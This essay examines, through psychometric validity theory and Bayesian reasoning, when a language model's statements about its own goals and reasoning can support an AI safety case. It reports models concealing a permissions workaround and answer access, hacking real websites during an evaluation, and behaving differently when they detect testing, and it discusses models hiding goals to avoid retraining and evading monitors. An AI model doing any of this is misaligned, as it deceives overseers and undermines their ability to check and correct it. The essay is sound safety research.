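# When Model Self-Reports Should Count as Evidence in a Safety Case

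## Self-reports, safety cases and the modern idea of validity

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and car making, health care and other fields later adopted it. Since about 2024, developers and governments have been adapting it to the most capable AI systems, most of them large language models.

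People can ask these systems about themselves, which they cannot do with reactors or aircraft. A self-report is a model's answer to a question about what it is aiming at, what it would do in an emergency, how it reached a conclusion, or what is happening inside it as it answers. Such a report is very easy to collect, and it seems to bear on the matters that outsiders find hardest to observe. Whether it deserves weight in a safety case depends on its validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a response for a particular use. Psychologists and survey researchers have argued about validity for most of a century, largely with human respondents in mind, and their work provides much of what is available for assessing a model's statements about itself.

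### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim about an outcome that the case has to establish. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the system's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains why they jointly imply it. Evidence, such as test results and reports from outside experts who tried to provoke harmful behaviour, supports the smaller claims. The scope specifies which model and safeguards the case covers and who has access. A developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator acts on it. They all start by presuming that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against deployment.

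In 2024 the natural argument was that the model was unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues note that for more capable systems, a developer would have to argue that safeguards work, or that the system will not use its capabilities to do harm. The second claim is about the model's inclinations, so it is tempting to use the model's own account of itself as evidence. Developers' risk reports already draw on such accounts.

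Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They object to presenting evidence for a claim without an argument that connects the two. Their example is a published framework that uses test evidence in this way to support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. It is easy to make the same mistake with a self-report. Suppose the claim is that a model has no hidden goals, and the evidence is a transcript in which the model denies having any. Someone still has to explain why the transcript bears on the claim, by arguing that the model interpreted the question as intended, that its answer depended on its goals, and that it would have answered differently if it had a hidden goal.

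### Four kinds of self-report

Self-reports differ in what would make them true, and so in how an outsider could check them.

| Subject of the report | Example question | What would make the answer true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Do you have goals you were not asked to pursue? | A lasting tendency to steer towards some outcome across many situations | Indirectly, from behaviour in many settings |
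| Likely behaviour | Would you copy your own files to avoid a shutdown? | What the model does when the situation arises | Stage the situation and watch |
| Reasoning | How did you arrive at that answer? | The computation that produced this particular answer | Change an input and see whether answer and explanation change accordingly |
| Internal states | Are you treating this conversation as a test? | The model's activations, the numbers passing through its network as it responds | Read or alter the activations |

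Reports about behaviour are the easiest to check but often the least useful, because researchers who can stage the situation can watch what the model does. The reports are worth having when nobody can stage the situation convincingly, but then nobody can confirm them. A model can report its reasoning by explaining an answer afterwards or by writing out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes its answer. Either can misdescribe the computation that produced the answer.

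Training shapes all four kinds, in two stages. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text, much of it from the web. That text includes people describing their own wants and moods, personality questionnaires, and stories about machines with secret plans. A pretrained network can continue a question about hidden goals in the style of any of these. Developers then train the network to act as an assistant, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the training makes the preferred ones more probable. If the raters like modest denials of ambition, the model will produce more of them, whatever its actual tendencies are.

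Both influences show up in models' answers to questionnaires. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists, Lin (2027) describes models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Rewarding agreeable answers can produce this kind of yes-saying. Web text over-represents majority opinions and common stereotypes, and a model trained on it may reproduce the statistical centre of that data so consistently that the result resembles a character trait.

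### From the test to the interpretation

In the 1930s psychologists called a test valid if it measured what it was supposed to measure. Bandalos (2018), in the textbook chapter *Validity*, points out that this definition gives little guidance when nobody can say exactly what the attribute is. Psychologists replaced it with a more practical rule, which was to compare the test with a criterion. Under this rule, a college entrance test is valid to the extent that its scores predict college grades. In 1946 the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates.

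That rule needs a trustworthy criterion, and for attributes such as anxiety there is none. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed this case in a 1955 paper that introduced construct validity. A construct is an attribute that no single observation defines. They proposed supporting a test of a construct in several ways. Groups that should differ according to theory should get different scores; Bandalos gives the example of gun owners on a scale of attitudes to gun control. Scores should correlate with other tests of the same attribute. Most ambitiously, researchers should work out and test a "nomological network", a system of laws that ties the construct to other constructs and to observations. A hidden goal in a language model is a construct in this sense, because the evidence for or against it has to come from a pattern of observations rather than any single one.

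Cronbach and Meehl presented construct validity partly as a fallback for tests that lacked a good criterion. Two years later, Jane Loevinger argued that construct validity was, from a scientific point of view, the whole of validity. She compared criterion-based prediction to learning to boil an egg by trial and error, and construct validation to learning the chemistry of proteins.

Samuel Messick developed the view of validity that most specialists now hold. His 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes validity as one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. Validity is therefore a property of the score's meaning, not of the test itself. Messick applied this principle to any way of recording consistent behaviour, and to objects and institutions as well as people, so his definition does not exclude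 language models.

Messick also grouped the ways an assessment can fail into two types. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment leaves out part of what it should cover. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than what the assessment is meant to measure affects the scores. One of Messick's examples is a reading test that gives falsely high scores to people who already know the passage. This example fits language models well, because their pretraining data may include many published questionnaires and discussions of them.

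From 1992 onwards, Michael Kane developed a practical method for making this judgement. The researcher writes out the proposed interpretation and use of the scores as a chain of inferences, then asks how plausible each inference is. More ambitious claims need more support. In Bandalos's example of a spelling test for eight-year-olds, the evidence may well justify using the scores to decide who needs more spelling practice, but it does not justify using them to make a child repeat the year. Kane's validity argument is close in form to a safety case, so it can be included as part of one. The validity argument covers the inference from the model's answer to what the answer indicates, and the rest of the safety case builds on that conclusion.

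### Five sources of evidence for one answer

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies, lists five sources of validity evidence. Suppose a model answers "No" when asked "Do you have goals you were not asked to pursue?", and a developer wants to read the answer as a sign that the model has no hidden goal.

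**Content.** The question's wording and coverage have to match what it is meant to measure. A single question covers very little. A model with no grand ambitions might still have a narrow tendency to favour its developer's products, and a general question about "goals" could easily miss it. The word "asked" is also unclear, because it could include or exclude traits such as politeness that come from training rather than a user's request. Lin calls thin coverage "domain undersampling" and adds that items may appear word for word in the training data, a problem that seldom occurs on the same scale in human testing. A better instrument would contain many questions about specific goals, in unfamiliar wording.

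**Response processes** are the steps by which a respondent gets from a question to an answer. The model's "No" might come from a process that is sensitive to its actual tendencies, or it might be a phrase that raters liked. With people, researchers can study these processes by recording response times or by using cognitive interviews to find out how respondents understood a question. But Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, cite a review in which only 1.8% of validity papers examined them. They also describe a study of a family-support scale, which found that people living alone and people living with others used different psychological processes to answer. If living arrangements can change how people arrive at their answers, it isn't safe to assume that a questionnaire that is valid for people is also valid for language models.

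A right answer can also come from a process that has nothing to do with the question. Lin describes an experiment using a test of social blunders, in which the respondent must judge whether a character knew that a remark would hurt. LLaMA2-70B did poorly on most related tasks but outscored both humans and GPT-4 on this one. It was biased towards answering that the character did not know, which was always correct in the original test. When the researchers added stories in which the character did know, the model failed to adjust. Similarly, a model that always denied having hidden goals would be right in every test where it had none.

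**Internal structure.** Answers to related questions should be consistent. A model that denies having extra goals should also agree that all its aims come from its training and instructions, however the question is worded. Consistency within a single conversation is weak evidence, because the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues, and coherent continuation alone tends to produce agreement. Asking the questions in separate conversations is a harder test.

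**Relations to other variables.** The model should answer "No" when it shows no goal-seeking behaviour and "Yes" when it has a hidden goal. Cronbach and Meehl's comparison of groups is unusually powerful here because researchers can create the groups themselves. They can train a model organism, a model with a deliberately implanted goal or behaviour, and compare its answers with those of an ordinary copy. Questionnaire studies give some reason to doubt that a model's answers will match its behaviour. In one that Lin cites, a model could score low on extraversion in a standard inventory and then respond to open-ended scenarios in a highly extraverted way.

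**Consequences.** The developer also has to consider what happens when people act on the answer. The more dangerous error is a false denial, where the model reports that it lacks a goal it actually has, because this could help to clear a dangerous system. If developers responded to each admission by training it away, later denials would also gradually become less informative. Messick distinguished bad outcomes caused by a flaw in the assessment, which count against its validity, from bad outcomes of an accurate result, which are matters of policy. A launch delay caused by a model truthfully reporting a goal would therefore not count against the validity of the question.

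Bandalos notes that a given use doesn't require all five sources of validity evidence. Which sources are needed depends on the links in the argument. Strong evidence for one link doesn't support another. For example, even a thousand consistent denials from a model don't show what process produced them.

### The causal view

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think this whole tradition is mistaken. They define a test as valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and variation in that attribute causes variation in the test's results. Correlations and theoretical networks may help someone find out whether a test is valid, but they do not make it valid. Messick treats validity as a judgement about evidence, whereas this definition makes it a fact about causation that does not depend on what anyone has shown.

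For many self-reports the two views would lead to the same verdict. They come apart in at least three sorts of case.

A model's training data might include documents describing it as careful with files, alongside many examples of careful behaviour. When asked whether it would delete a user's files without permission, the model answers "No", and in tests it almost never does. This report is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does, but it may not be grounded, meaning caused by the tendency it describes. The documents could have produced the answer while the examples separately produced the behaviour. An argument in Kane's style could still accept the answer for a narrow use, such as predicting behaviour in settings like those already tested, but under the causal definition an ungrounded answer does not measure the tendency at all. The disagreement matters in practice because later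 training could change how the model handles files without changing how it describes itself, and the model would then keep giving the same answer after it had become false.

In the opposite case, a report has a real causal link that is too weak to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models with a hidden goal admit it 5% of the time, that models without one falsely claim one 1% of the time, and that the goal itself causes the difference. Both of Borsboom's conditions hold, so the question is valid. Suppose also that a developer starts with a 10% suspicion that a goal is present. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. It is 0.05/0.01, or 5, for "Yes" and 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, for "No". A "No" therefore lowers the suspicion from 10% to roughly 9.6%. An admission would be worth investigating, but a denial gives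 almost no support for deployment, and using it as support is invalid on Messick's or Kane's view.

Some self-report questions concern attributes that a model may not have. A model can endorse the sentence "I worry about the future", but Lin observes that human anxiety presupposes a persistent self, an experience of time and a body that threats can harm, none of which anyone has established for current models. If a model has no anxiety, then on the causal view there is nothing to measure. A supporter of Kane could instead validate a smaller claim, such as that the score summarises a pattern in the model's language. It is easier to argue that a model has goals than that it has anxiety, since a goal can be a stable tendency to steer towards an outcome, which requires no feelings.

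Bandalos, following the measurement theorist Keith Markus, regards the part of this quarrel about whether validity belongs to tests or to interpretations as a pseudo-argument, because validity relates a test to its scoring, interpretation and use all at once. That seems right about the wording, but the causal condition is harder to dismiss. In a safety case, it is probably sensible to include that condition as one part of the validity argument. It is unnecessary when the report only has to predict behaviour much like the behaviour already observed, but essential when the report has to hold in untested circumstances, which are usually the ones that matter in a safety case.

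### Lin's framework for language models

Lin's dual-validity framework makes a similar combination. It joins the psychometric tradition of Cronbach, Meehl and Messick, which concerns what a score means, with experimental design, which concerns whether a manipulation caused a result. Research on models needs both because the same output often serves as the measurement and as the outcome of the experiment. If a model organism and its ordinary copy answer differently, the implanted goal may be the cause, but so may a difference in prompt wording or in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Researchers also can't treat a thousand answers from one model as answers from a thousand respondents.

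Lin asks for more evidence as the claim becomes stronger. Using a model to sort other people's texts requires evidence of accuracy and reliability. Describing the model itself in psychological terms requires the full psychometric case, and claims that a model simulates people or explains human thought require still more. A companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026), turns these requirements into a checklist that calls for interventions on a model's internal workings only when the claim is to explain human thought. This restriction suits psychology better than safety engineering, because the claim that a report tracks a model's own hidden goal depends just as heavily on mechanism, even though it has no bearing on human minds.

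Lin's scheme puts reliability first because a measure's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, for example, cannot correlate above about 0.63 with anything. Models' answers have often been unreliable. In one study, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had appeared to hold. Much of this evidence comes from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries, and the size of the effects may not carry over to the models of late 2026. Stable answers would not be enough either, because a model at a temperature of zero gives nearly the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong.

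Lin warns most sharply against relying on face validity, the impression that a measure works because it looks as if it should. Researchers may conclude that a model reasons morally because it writes sensibly about moral dilemmas, or that it has access to its motives because it describes them calmly and candidly. Lin calls the result a "measurement phantom", a regularity in the output that researchers mistake for a psychological fact. Lin proposes defining models' attributes in testable terms. Introspection, for example, means a system's capacity to monitor, control and accurately report its own internal activations. Anyone who credits a model with introspection has to show that its reports are accurate, and their fluency does not count as evidence of accuracy.

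## What a safety case would infer from a model's report

Suppose a model says it has no hidden goal, and a developer wants to conclude that the risk from hidden goals is low. A validity argument in Kane's style would have to cover at least five inferences between the two:

1. The model understood the question as the developer meant it.
2. The model has access to the fact, in the sense that its answer can depend on whether the goal exists.
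3. The model answered truthfully.
4. The answer also holds in contexts other than the interview.
5. The fact bears on the risk.

### What would defeat each step

"Hidden goal" has no fixed meaning in ordinary English. A model might take "hidden" to mean deliberately concealed and leave out a goal that nobody has asked it about, or take "goal" to mean a plan and leave out a steady tendency. "You" could refer to the trained network or to the assistant character it produces, so a "No" could be true of the character and false of the network. If the answer changes when the interviewer replaces "goal" with a description of the specific behaviour, the model may have misunderstood the question.

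Access is harder to establish. An interview usually takes place in a fresh conversation, where the model has no record of its computations in any other. It can draw only on what training left in its weights, the fixed numbers that define the network, and training can instil a tendency without instilling an accurate description of it. This gap could be wide under the definition of misalignment used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the definition, which makes misalignment "a latent property of a specific computation". A computation counts as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The computation need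 not be observable, and scheming within a single forward pass, the one run through the network that produces a token, would count. Anthropic allows that full understanding might take interpretability tools that do not yet exist. There is no particular reason to expect the model's own answer to make up for the missing tools, so a denial could be false without being deceptive.

Deception is the defeater people usually have in mind. If a model's goal depends on its staying in use, admitting the goal would work against it, especially if the goal is alarming. Denial rates measured on harmless implanted quirks may therefore understate how often a model would deny a dangerous goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview documents concealment on a smaller scale. In one case the model covered up a workaround for a permissions restriction, and in another it covered up its access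 to a correct answer. These cases concern single tasks rather than lasting goals, but they make it hard to treat truthfulness as the default.

A model's truthful answer in an interview may not hold in other situations. Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs and so should show up in training or testing, from context-dependent misalignment, whose triggers are narrow enough for tests to miss. Mowshowitz objects that the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a chance to gain a great deal. An interview would then lack the trigger present in the dangerous situation.

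Recent models often detect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects the figures from Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That omission also matters for interviews, because a direct question about hidden goals probably looks more like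 a test than most audit scenarios do.

The last inference, from the absence of a hidden goal to low risk, can fail even if the model's answer is true in every situation. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives three reasons why a model with access to an organisation's systems might cause serious damage: it might persistently pursue dangerous goals, it might pursue them only occasionally, or it might make a more innocent kind of mistake when the stakes are high. A model could truthfully deny having a hidden goal and still be dangerous for the third reason. It could also do harm while pursuing a goal that the user gave it. Anthropic's April risk update for Mythos Preview described a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and the goals in those cases were not hidden.

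### How far a denial or an admission moves the estimate

Understanding, access and truthfulness together determine how often a model with a hidden goal would admit it. To know what a report is worth, a developer also needs the rate at which models without such a goal would falsely admit one. Bayes' rule combines the two:

*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

*likelihood ratio = P(report | goal) ÷ P(report | no goal)*

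P(report | goal) is the probability that a model with the goal gives that report. The odds are the probability that the model has the goal divided by the probability that it does not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer puts the chance that its model has a dangerous hidden goal at 5%. A model with the goal would deny it 90% of the time, and a model without it would deny it 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a denial is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which lowers the estimate from 5% to about 4.6%. The likelihood ratio for an admission is 0.10/0.01, or 10, which raises the estimate from 5% to about 34%.

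In a hypothetical group of 10,000 models, 500 have a hidden goal. Of those, 50 admit it and 450 deny it. Of the 9,500 models without a hidden goal, 95 falsely admit to one and 9,405 deny having one. About a third of the 145 admissions are therefore true, while the 9,855 models that deny having a hidden goal include 450 of the 500 dangerous ones. Because nearly every model denies having a hidden goal, a denial does little to separate the dangerous models from the rest.

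More generally, let *a* be the admission rate among models with the goal and *f* the rate of false admissions among models without it. An admission has a likelihood ratio of *a/f*, so it can be strong evidence even when *a* is small, if *f* is much smaller. A denial has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *a*)/(1 − *f*), which is at least 1 − *a*. If only a tenth of models with the goal would admit it, a denial cannot reduce the odds that a model has the goal by more than a tenth, however small *f* is.

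For a denial to lower the estimate from 5% to 0.5%, the odds have to fall from 1 to 19 to 1 to 199, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 0.095. Even if no harmless model ever made a false admission, more than 90% of models with the goal would have to admit it. This requirement is hard to meet because an informative admission depends on all of the first three inferences. If understanding, access and truthfulness were equally reliable, each would have to succeed about 97% of the time, given that the ones before it had. In experiments, how often models with implanted goals deny them varies a good deal with the model and the method of questioning.

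Asking again does not solve the problem, because repeated denials are not independent evidence. A model that conceals a goal the first time will probably conceal it again, and a model that has no access to its goal will not gain access through repetition. If the denials were independent, each with a ratio of 0.91, 25 of them would be enough to reach 0.5%. In the extreme case, where 90% of the dangerous models always deny and the rest always admit, the second denial adds no evidence.

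A developer is likely to interview a model that has already passed behavioural tests. Those tests will have caught some of the models whose goals were easy to detect, and the dangerous ones that remain may be unusually good at concealment or unusually bad at describing themselves. The relevant denial rate is therefore the rate among models that the earlier tests would have missed, which could be well above the rate among all models with hidden goals. A developer who multiplied the test and interview results as if they were independent would be too confident.

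Admissions have their own weaknesses, most of which come from a higher rate of false admissions. If a prompt sets up a story about a machine with secret plans, the model may continue the story, so models with and without a hidden goal may "confess" about equally often. A leading question can have a similar effect, especially on a model whose training rewarded agreement. The effect of training a model to confess depends on whether the training rewards only accurate confessions or any confession. The table applies the same 5% starting estimate to four invented cases.

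| Case | Admission rate with the goal | Admission rate without it | Estimate after a denial | Estimate after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 1% | 4.6% | 34% |
| Leading questions | 20% | 15% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| Training that produces confessions almost regardless of the facts | 95% | 90% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Training that produces mostly accurate confessions, with many false alarms | 95% | 30% | 0.4% | 14% |

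In the last case, training has made an admission less informative than in the original example but a denial far more informative. That could be worthwhile for a safety case, because denials would now provide some evidence, though the developer would have to investigate many false alarms. The developer would also need evidence that the accuracy extends beyond the kinds of goal used in the training, since otherwise the 95% figure can't be applied to the goal in question.

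Admissions also have a practical advantage that the ratio leaves out, because they can contain details to check. If a model admits that it weakens code written for a particular company, investigators can examine the code. What they find then becomes the evidence against the model, and it no longer matters much whether the admission came from introspection, suggestion or luck. An admission can therefore be a useful lead even when it proves little by itself. A denial rarely offers anything so specific to check, but a developer would rather cite a denial, because a safety case has to support the claim that risk is low.

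### What the 2026 risk reports rest on

Anthropic's risk reports show how one developer argues about hidden goals in practice. They grew out of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. The policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Later that month it rewrote the policy to include regular risk reports on all its deployed models.

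In the February risk report, Anthropic makes four claims about sabotage by Opus 4.6. First, experience with earlier models and the incentives in training make dangerous goals unlikely from the outset. Second, the alignment assessment, which tests for unwanted behaviour and motives, found no dangerous coherent goals, meaning ones that the model pursues consistently across many situations. Third, the model could not have undermined that assessment. Fourth, the model has limited ability to reason out of sight or to carry out long software tasks. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

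None of these claims rests mainly on the model's answers about its own goals. The third claim addresses the worry about deception with evidence about the model's abilities, which comes from tests of sabotage and hidden messages, exercises with model organisms, and exploratory studies of the model's internals. A developer can argue this way without trusting the model, as long as the model is not good enough at deception to distort the tests. Anthropic does not believe that the model's deception capabilities "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence", which leaves open that the model has some.

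The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a more elaborate argument, with eight claims, about Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. The report divides the main risk into known misalignment, unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown severe misalignment that is context-dependent. As Mowshowitz explains, Anthropic then treats each part as the product of three quantities: the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. A model's denial of hidden goals could be direct evidence only about the first quantity, the probability of misalignment.

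To assess the risk of unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relies on experience with its earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the models in question, and the alignment assessment. Much of this argument rests on not having observed severe misalignment. The calculation is the same as for a denial. If *d* is the probability that Anthropic would have noticed misalignment if it existed, and false alarms are rare, then noticing nothing multiplies the odds of misalignment by about 1 − *d*. An initial estimate of 5% falls to about 2.6% if *d* is 50%, and to about 0.5% if *d* is 90%.

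This is why the first of the eight claims is important. It is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to misbehave without leaving traces that overseers would catch. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence for it is that the models did poorly on tests of reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their chain of thought, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. The risk reports depend on self-report most heavily here, through the assumption that a model's written reasoning would reveal a harmful plan.

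Mowshowitz thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour as reliably as it supposes. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, carried out after similar trouble at OpenAI. The episode counts against a high value of *d*, because Anthropic initially missed conduct that its records showed. It is not evidence that the models can hide things, since reviewing those records was enough to find the conduct.

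Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The models' actions and what the company had failed to notice counted for more in that rating than anything a model had reported about itself.

Anthropic included one model's words at length in the August report, in a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Mowshowitz mentions that the review raised a concern about whether the measures Anthropic later used to assess alignment had shaped training. Unlike an answer about hidden goals, the review points to particular sections of the document, so a human reader can check its criticism without relying on Claude's honesty. But a reviewing model with a hidden goal might leave out the most important flaw,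 so the absence of further objections supports the safety argument about as weakly as a denial of hidden goals would.

Human self-report plays a larger part in at least one conclusion. In February Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development as very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff about what Opus 4.6 could do. The evaluation organisation METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported that conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). Human reports also need a validity argument.

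### Model interviews in system cards

Anthropic interviews its models, but it presents the results mainly as evidence about their welfare. For Mythos Preview, it ran automated interviews about the model's circumstances and longer manual interviews that gave the model more context. While the model answered questions about its circumstances, Anthropic also used emotion probes, which read representations of emotion concepts from the model's activations. The outside research group Eleos AI Research and a clinical psychiatrist each made a separate assessment. Anthropic concluded from this work that Mythos Preview "appears to be the most psychologically settled model we have trained", but it remained deeply uncertain whether Claude has experiences that matter morally.

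That conclusion rests partly on self-reports, but the same system card's conclusion about misalignment risk does not appear to. Anthropic separately describes this risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and refers readers to the April risk update. The card's alignment assessment draws on behavioural evidence from pilot use, monitoring during training, automated audits and external testing, and on studies of the model's internals. The emotion probes are a sensible addition to the interviews because they give some independent evidence about what is happening inside the model as it answers, though they do not show whether the internal representation caused the answer.

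The company's welfare findings may be a reasonable provisional summary of how the model responds and still offer very little support for a claim about sabotage. To infer from a model's apparent contentment that it is less likely to resent its developer or resist retraining, a safety case would need the whole chain of inference again, plus the premise that contented models are safer. Training a model to sound settled could produce the same interview whether or not its other tendencies had changed.

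Later system cards mostly take their risk conclusions from earlier assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, argues that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already rated as posing very low alignment risk. By September the baseline was the August report, which Anthropic used in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 to keep the overall risk at "low".

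The November 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The card again includes a welfare assessment, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) found few surprises in it. Anthropic still presents its conclusion about alignment risk separately from the welfare findings, as a change from the previous risk assessment.

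## Which process produces the report

A model's denial of hidden goals reads the same whether it depends on the model's goals or is a habit that training rewarded. A developer who wants to cite the denial therefore needs evidence about the process that produced it.

### Testing the process behind an answer

Lin defines response-process evidence for language models as evidence that the mechanism generating an answer matches the process assumed by the interpretation of that answer. For example, anyone who reads "I have no hidden goals" as information about the model's goals assumes that those goals affect the answer.

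Kane and Robert Mislevy apply Kane's method to assumptions of this kind in a chapter of Ercikan and Pellegrino's *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (2017). They advise researchers to focus on the most doubtful assumptions. The main threat to an interpretation is that some other process produced the same performance. If an interpretation survives all reasonable challenges, researchers can accept it until new evidence casts doubt on it.

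Padilla and Benítez give the example of a set of maths and reading tests for adult learners in Massachusetts. The test developers wanted to treat the scores as measures of proficiency, but they listed three other possible explanations: people were guessing without reading the questions, were not taking the test seriously, or did not have enough time. All three should affect how long people spend on each question, so the developers measured response times, and the results largely allowed them to reject these explanations. They could not have done this from the scores alone, because a lucky guess earns the same mark as a worked solution.

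With people, the more direct method is to ask how they reached their answers. A language model's reply to that question is another self-report, which also needs validating. But researchers can search the text a model learned from, question copies saved at different points in its training, and switch off parts of its network, none of which they can do with a person.

### Four stages of answering a question

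To find where errors in survey answers arise, researchers often use a four-stage account that the psychologist Roger Tourangeau set out in 1984. A respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant information, forms a judgement and fits that judgement to the answers on offer. The table lists what each stage could mean in a language model.

| Stage | In a person | In a language model | Possible failure |
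|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Working out what the question asks | Representing the question, including what "you" and "goal" refer to | The model answers about AI assistants in general |
| Retrieval | Recalling facts or feelings | Drawing on the weights, the conversation so far or current activations | A tendency shapes the model's choices but has no effect on its self-description |
| Judgement | Weighing the information and deciding how frank to be | Combining the sources into an answer, possibly one suited to the audience | The model represents the goal but settles on a denial |
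| Response | Choosing an option or putting the answer into words | Producing tokens in the requested format | A one-word limit turns an uncertain answer into "No" |

Some versions of the model include honesty in the judgement stage. *Best practice versus actual practice*, an audit of how medical education researchers test their surveys, includes both deciding whether to tell the truth and estimating what harm an answer might do in that stage. In *Qualitative assessment of the primary care outcomes questionnaire*, researchers checked at the same stage whether patients had a hidden agenda or wanted to give a socially desirable answer.

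Separating the stages helps because problems at each stage need different remedies. *Surveying the quality of bereavement support within a service setting* reports a pilot survey of bereaved people that found 52 difficulties with comprehension, 18 with judgement, 15 with response and only four with retrieval. Better wording and administration can fix many of these problems. Retrieval may well be the bigger problem for a model, and rewording a question will not supply information that the answering process cannot use.

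The stages are only a rough guide, even for people. *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (Tourangeau, 2018) finds the four-stage model still useful but argues that it needs additions to cover motivation and the social side of an interview. A language model may not go through four distinct steps. If training has paired a question with a stock reply often enough, the network can produce that reply without retrieving anything about itself.

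This possibility complicates comparisons between models. In *Measurement*, a chapter on ageing and self-report, the psychologist Norbert Schwarz warns that when old and young people give different answers, the cause may be a true difference, a difference in how they respond, or an unknown mixture of both. If a new model reports fewer unwanted tendencies than its predecessor, the same three explanations are possible.

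### Five processes that could produce a denial

At least five processes could lead a model to deny having a hidden goal.

A model's self-report may repeat a trained formula. Post-training can make a particular reply the default for a whole class of questions, whether or not that reply is true of the model.

A model's self-report may rely on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Most assistants probably have no elaborate secret plans, so "No" is a reasonable guess when any of them is asked whether it has one. Such an answer can be well informed and consistent but contain nothing specific to the model. An outside observer with the same knowledge would do as well.

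A model may infer its answer to a question about itself from the conversation. After helping politely with a spreadsheet for twenty turns, it can describe itself as helpful based on the transcript, which a stranger could also use to reach that conclusion.

It may conceal the goal deliberately, because the denial serves that goal or avoids retraining.

Finally, it may have access to the fact, so that its answer depends on whether the goal is there.

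These explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers vary one thing at a time.

| Process | Change the goal, keep the question | Keep the goal, change the wording or setting |
|---|---|---|
| Trained formula | Same answer | The answer may change once the usual cue for the formula is missing |
| General knowledge | Same answer | Much the same answer |
| Inference from the conversation | Same answer, unless the goal has already shown itself in the conversation | The answer follows the evidence in the conversation, including false evidence that researchers plant there |
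| Deliberate concealment | The model denies the goal when it has it | Admissions become more likely when the model has less to lose |
| Access, with an honest answer | The answer changes to match | Same answer |

If a model gives the same report when the question is reworded, it is less likely to be reciting a formula, but it could still be drawing on general knowledge. Deliberately hiding a goal requires access to it, as honest reporting does, because a model can't set out to hide a goal that it doesn't represent in some form. A developer therefore needs to know both that the goal affects the answer and that it makes the answer more truthful.

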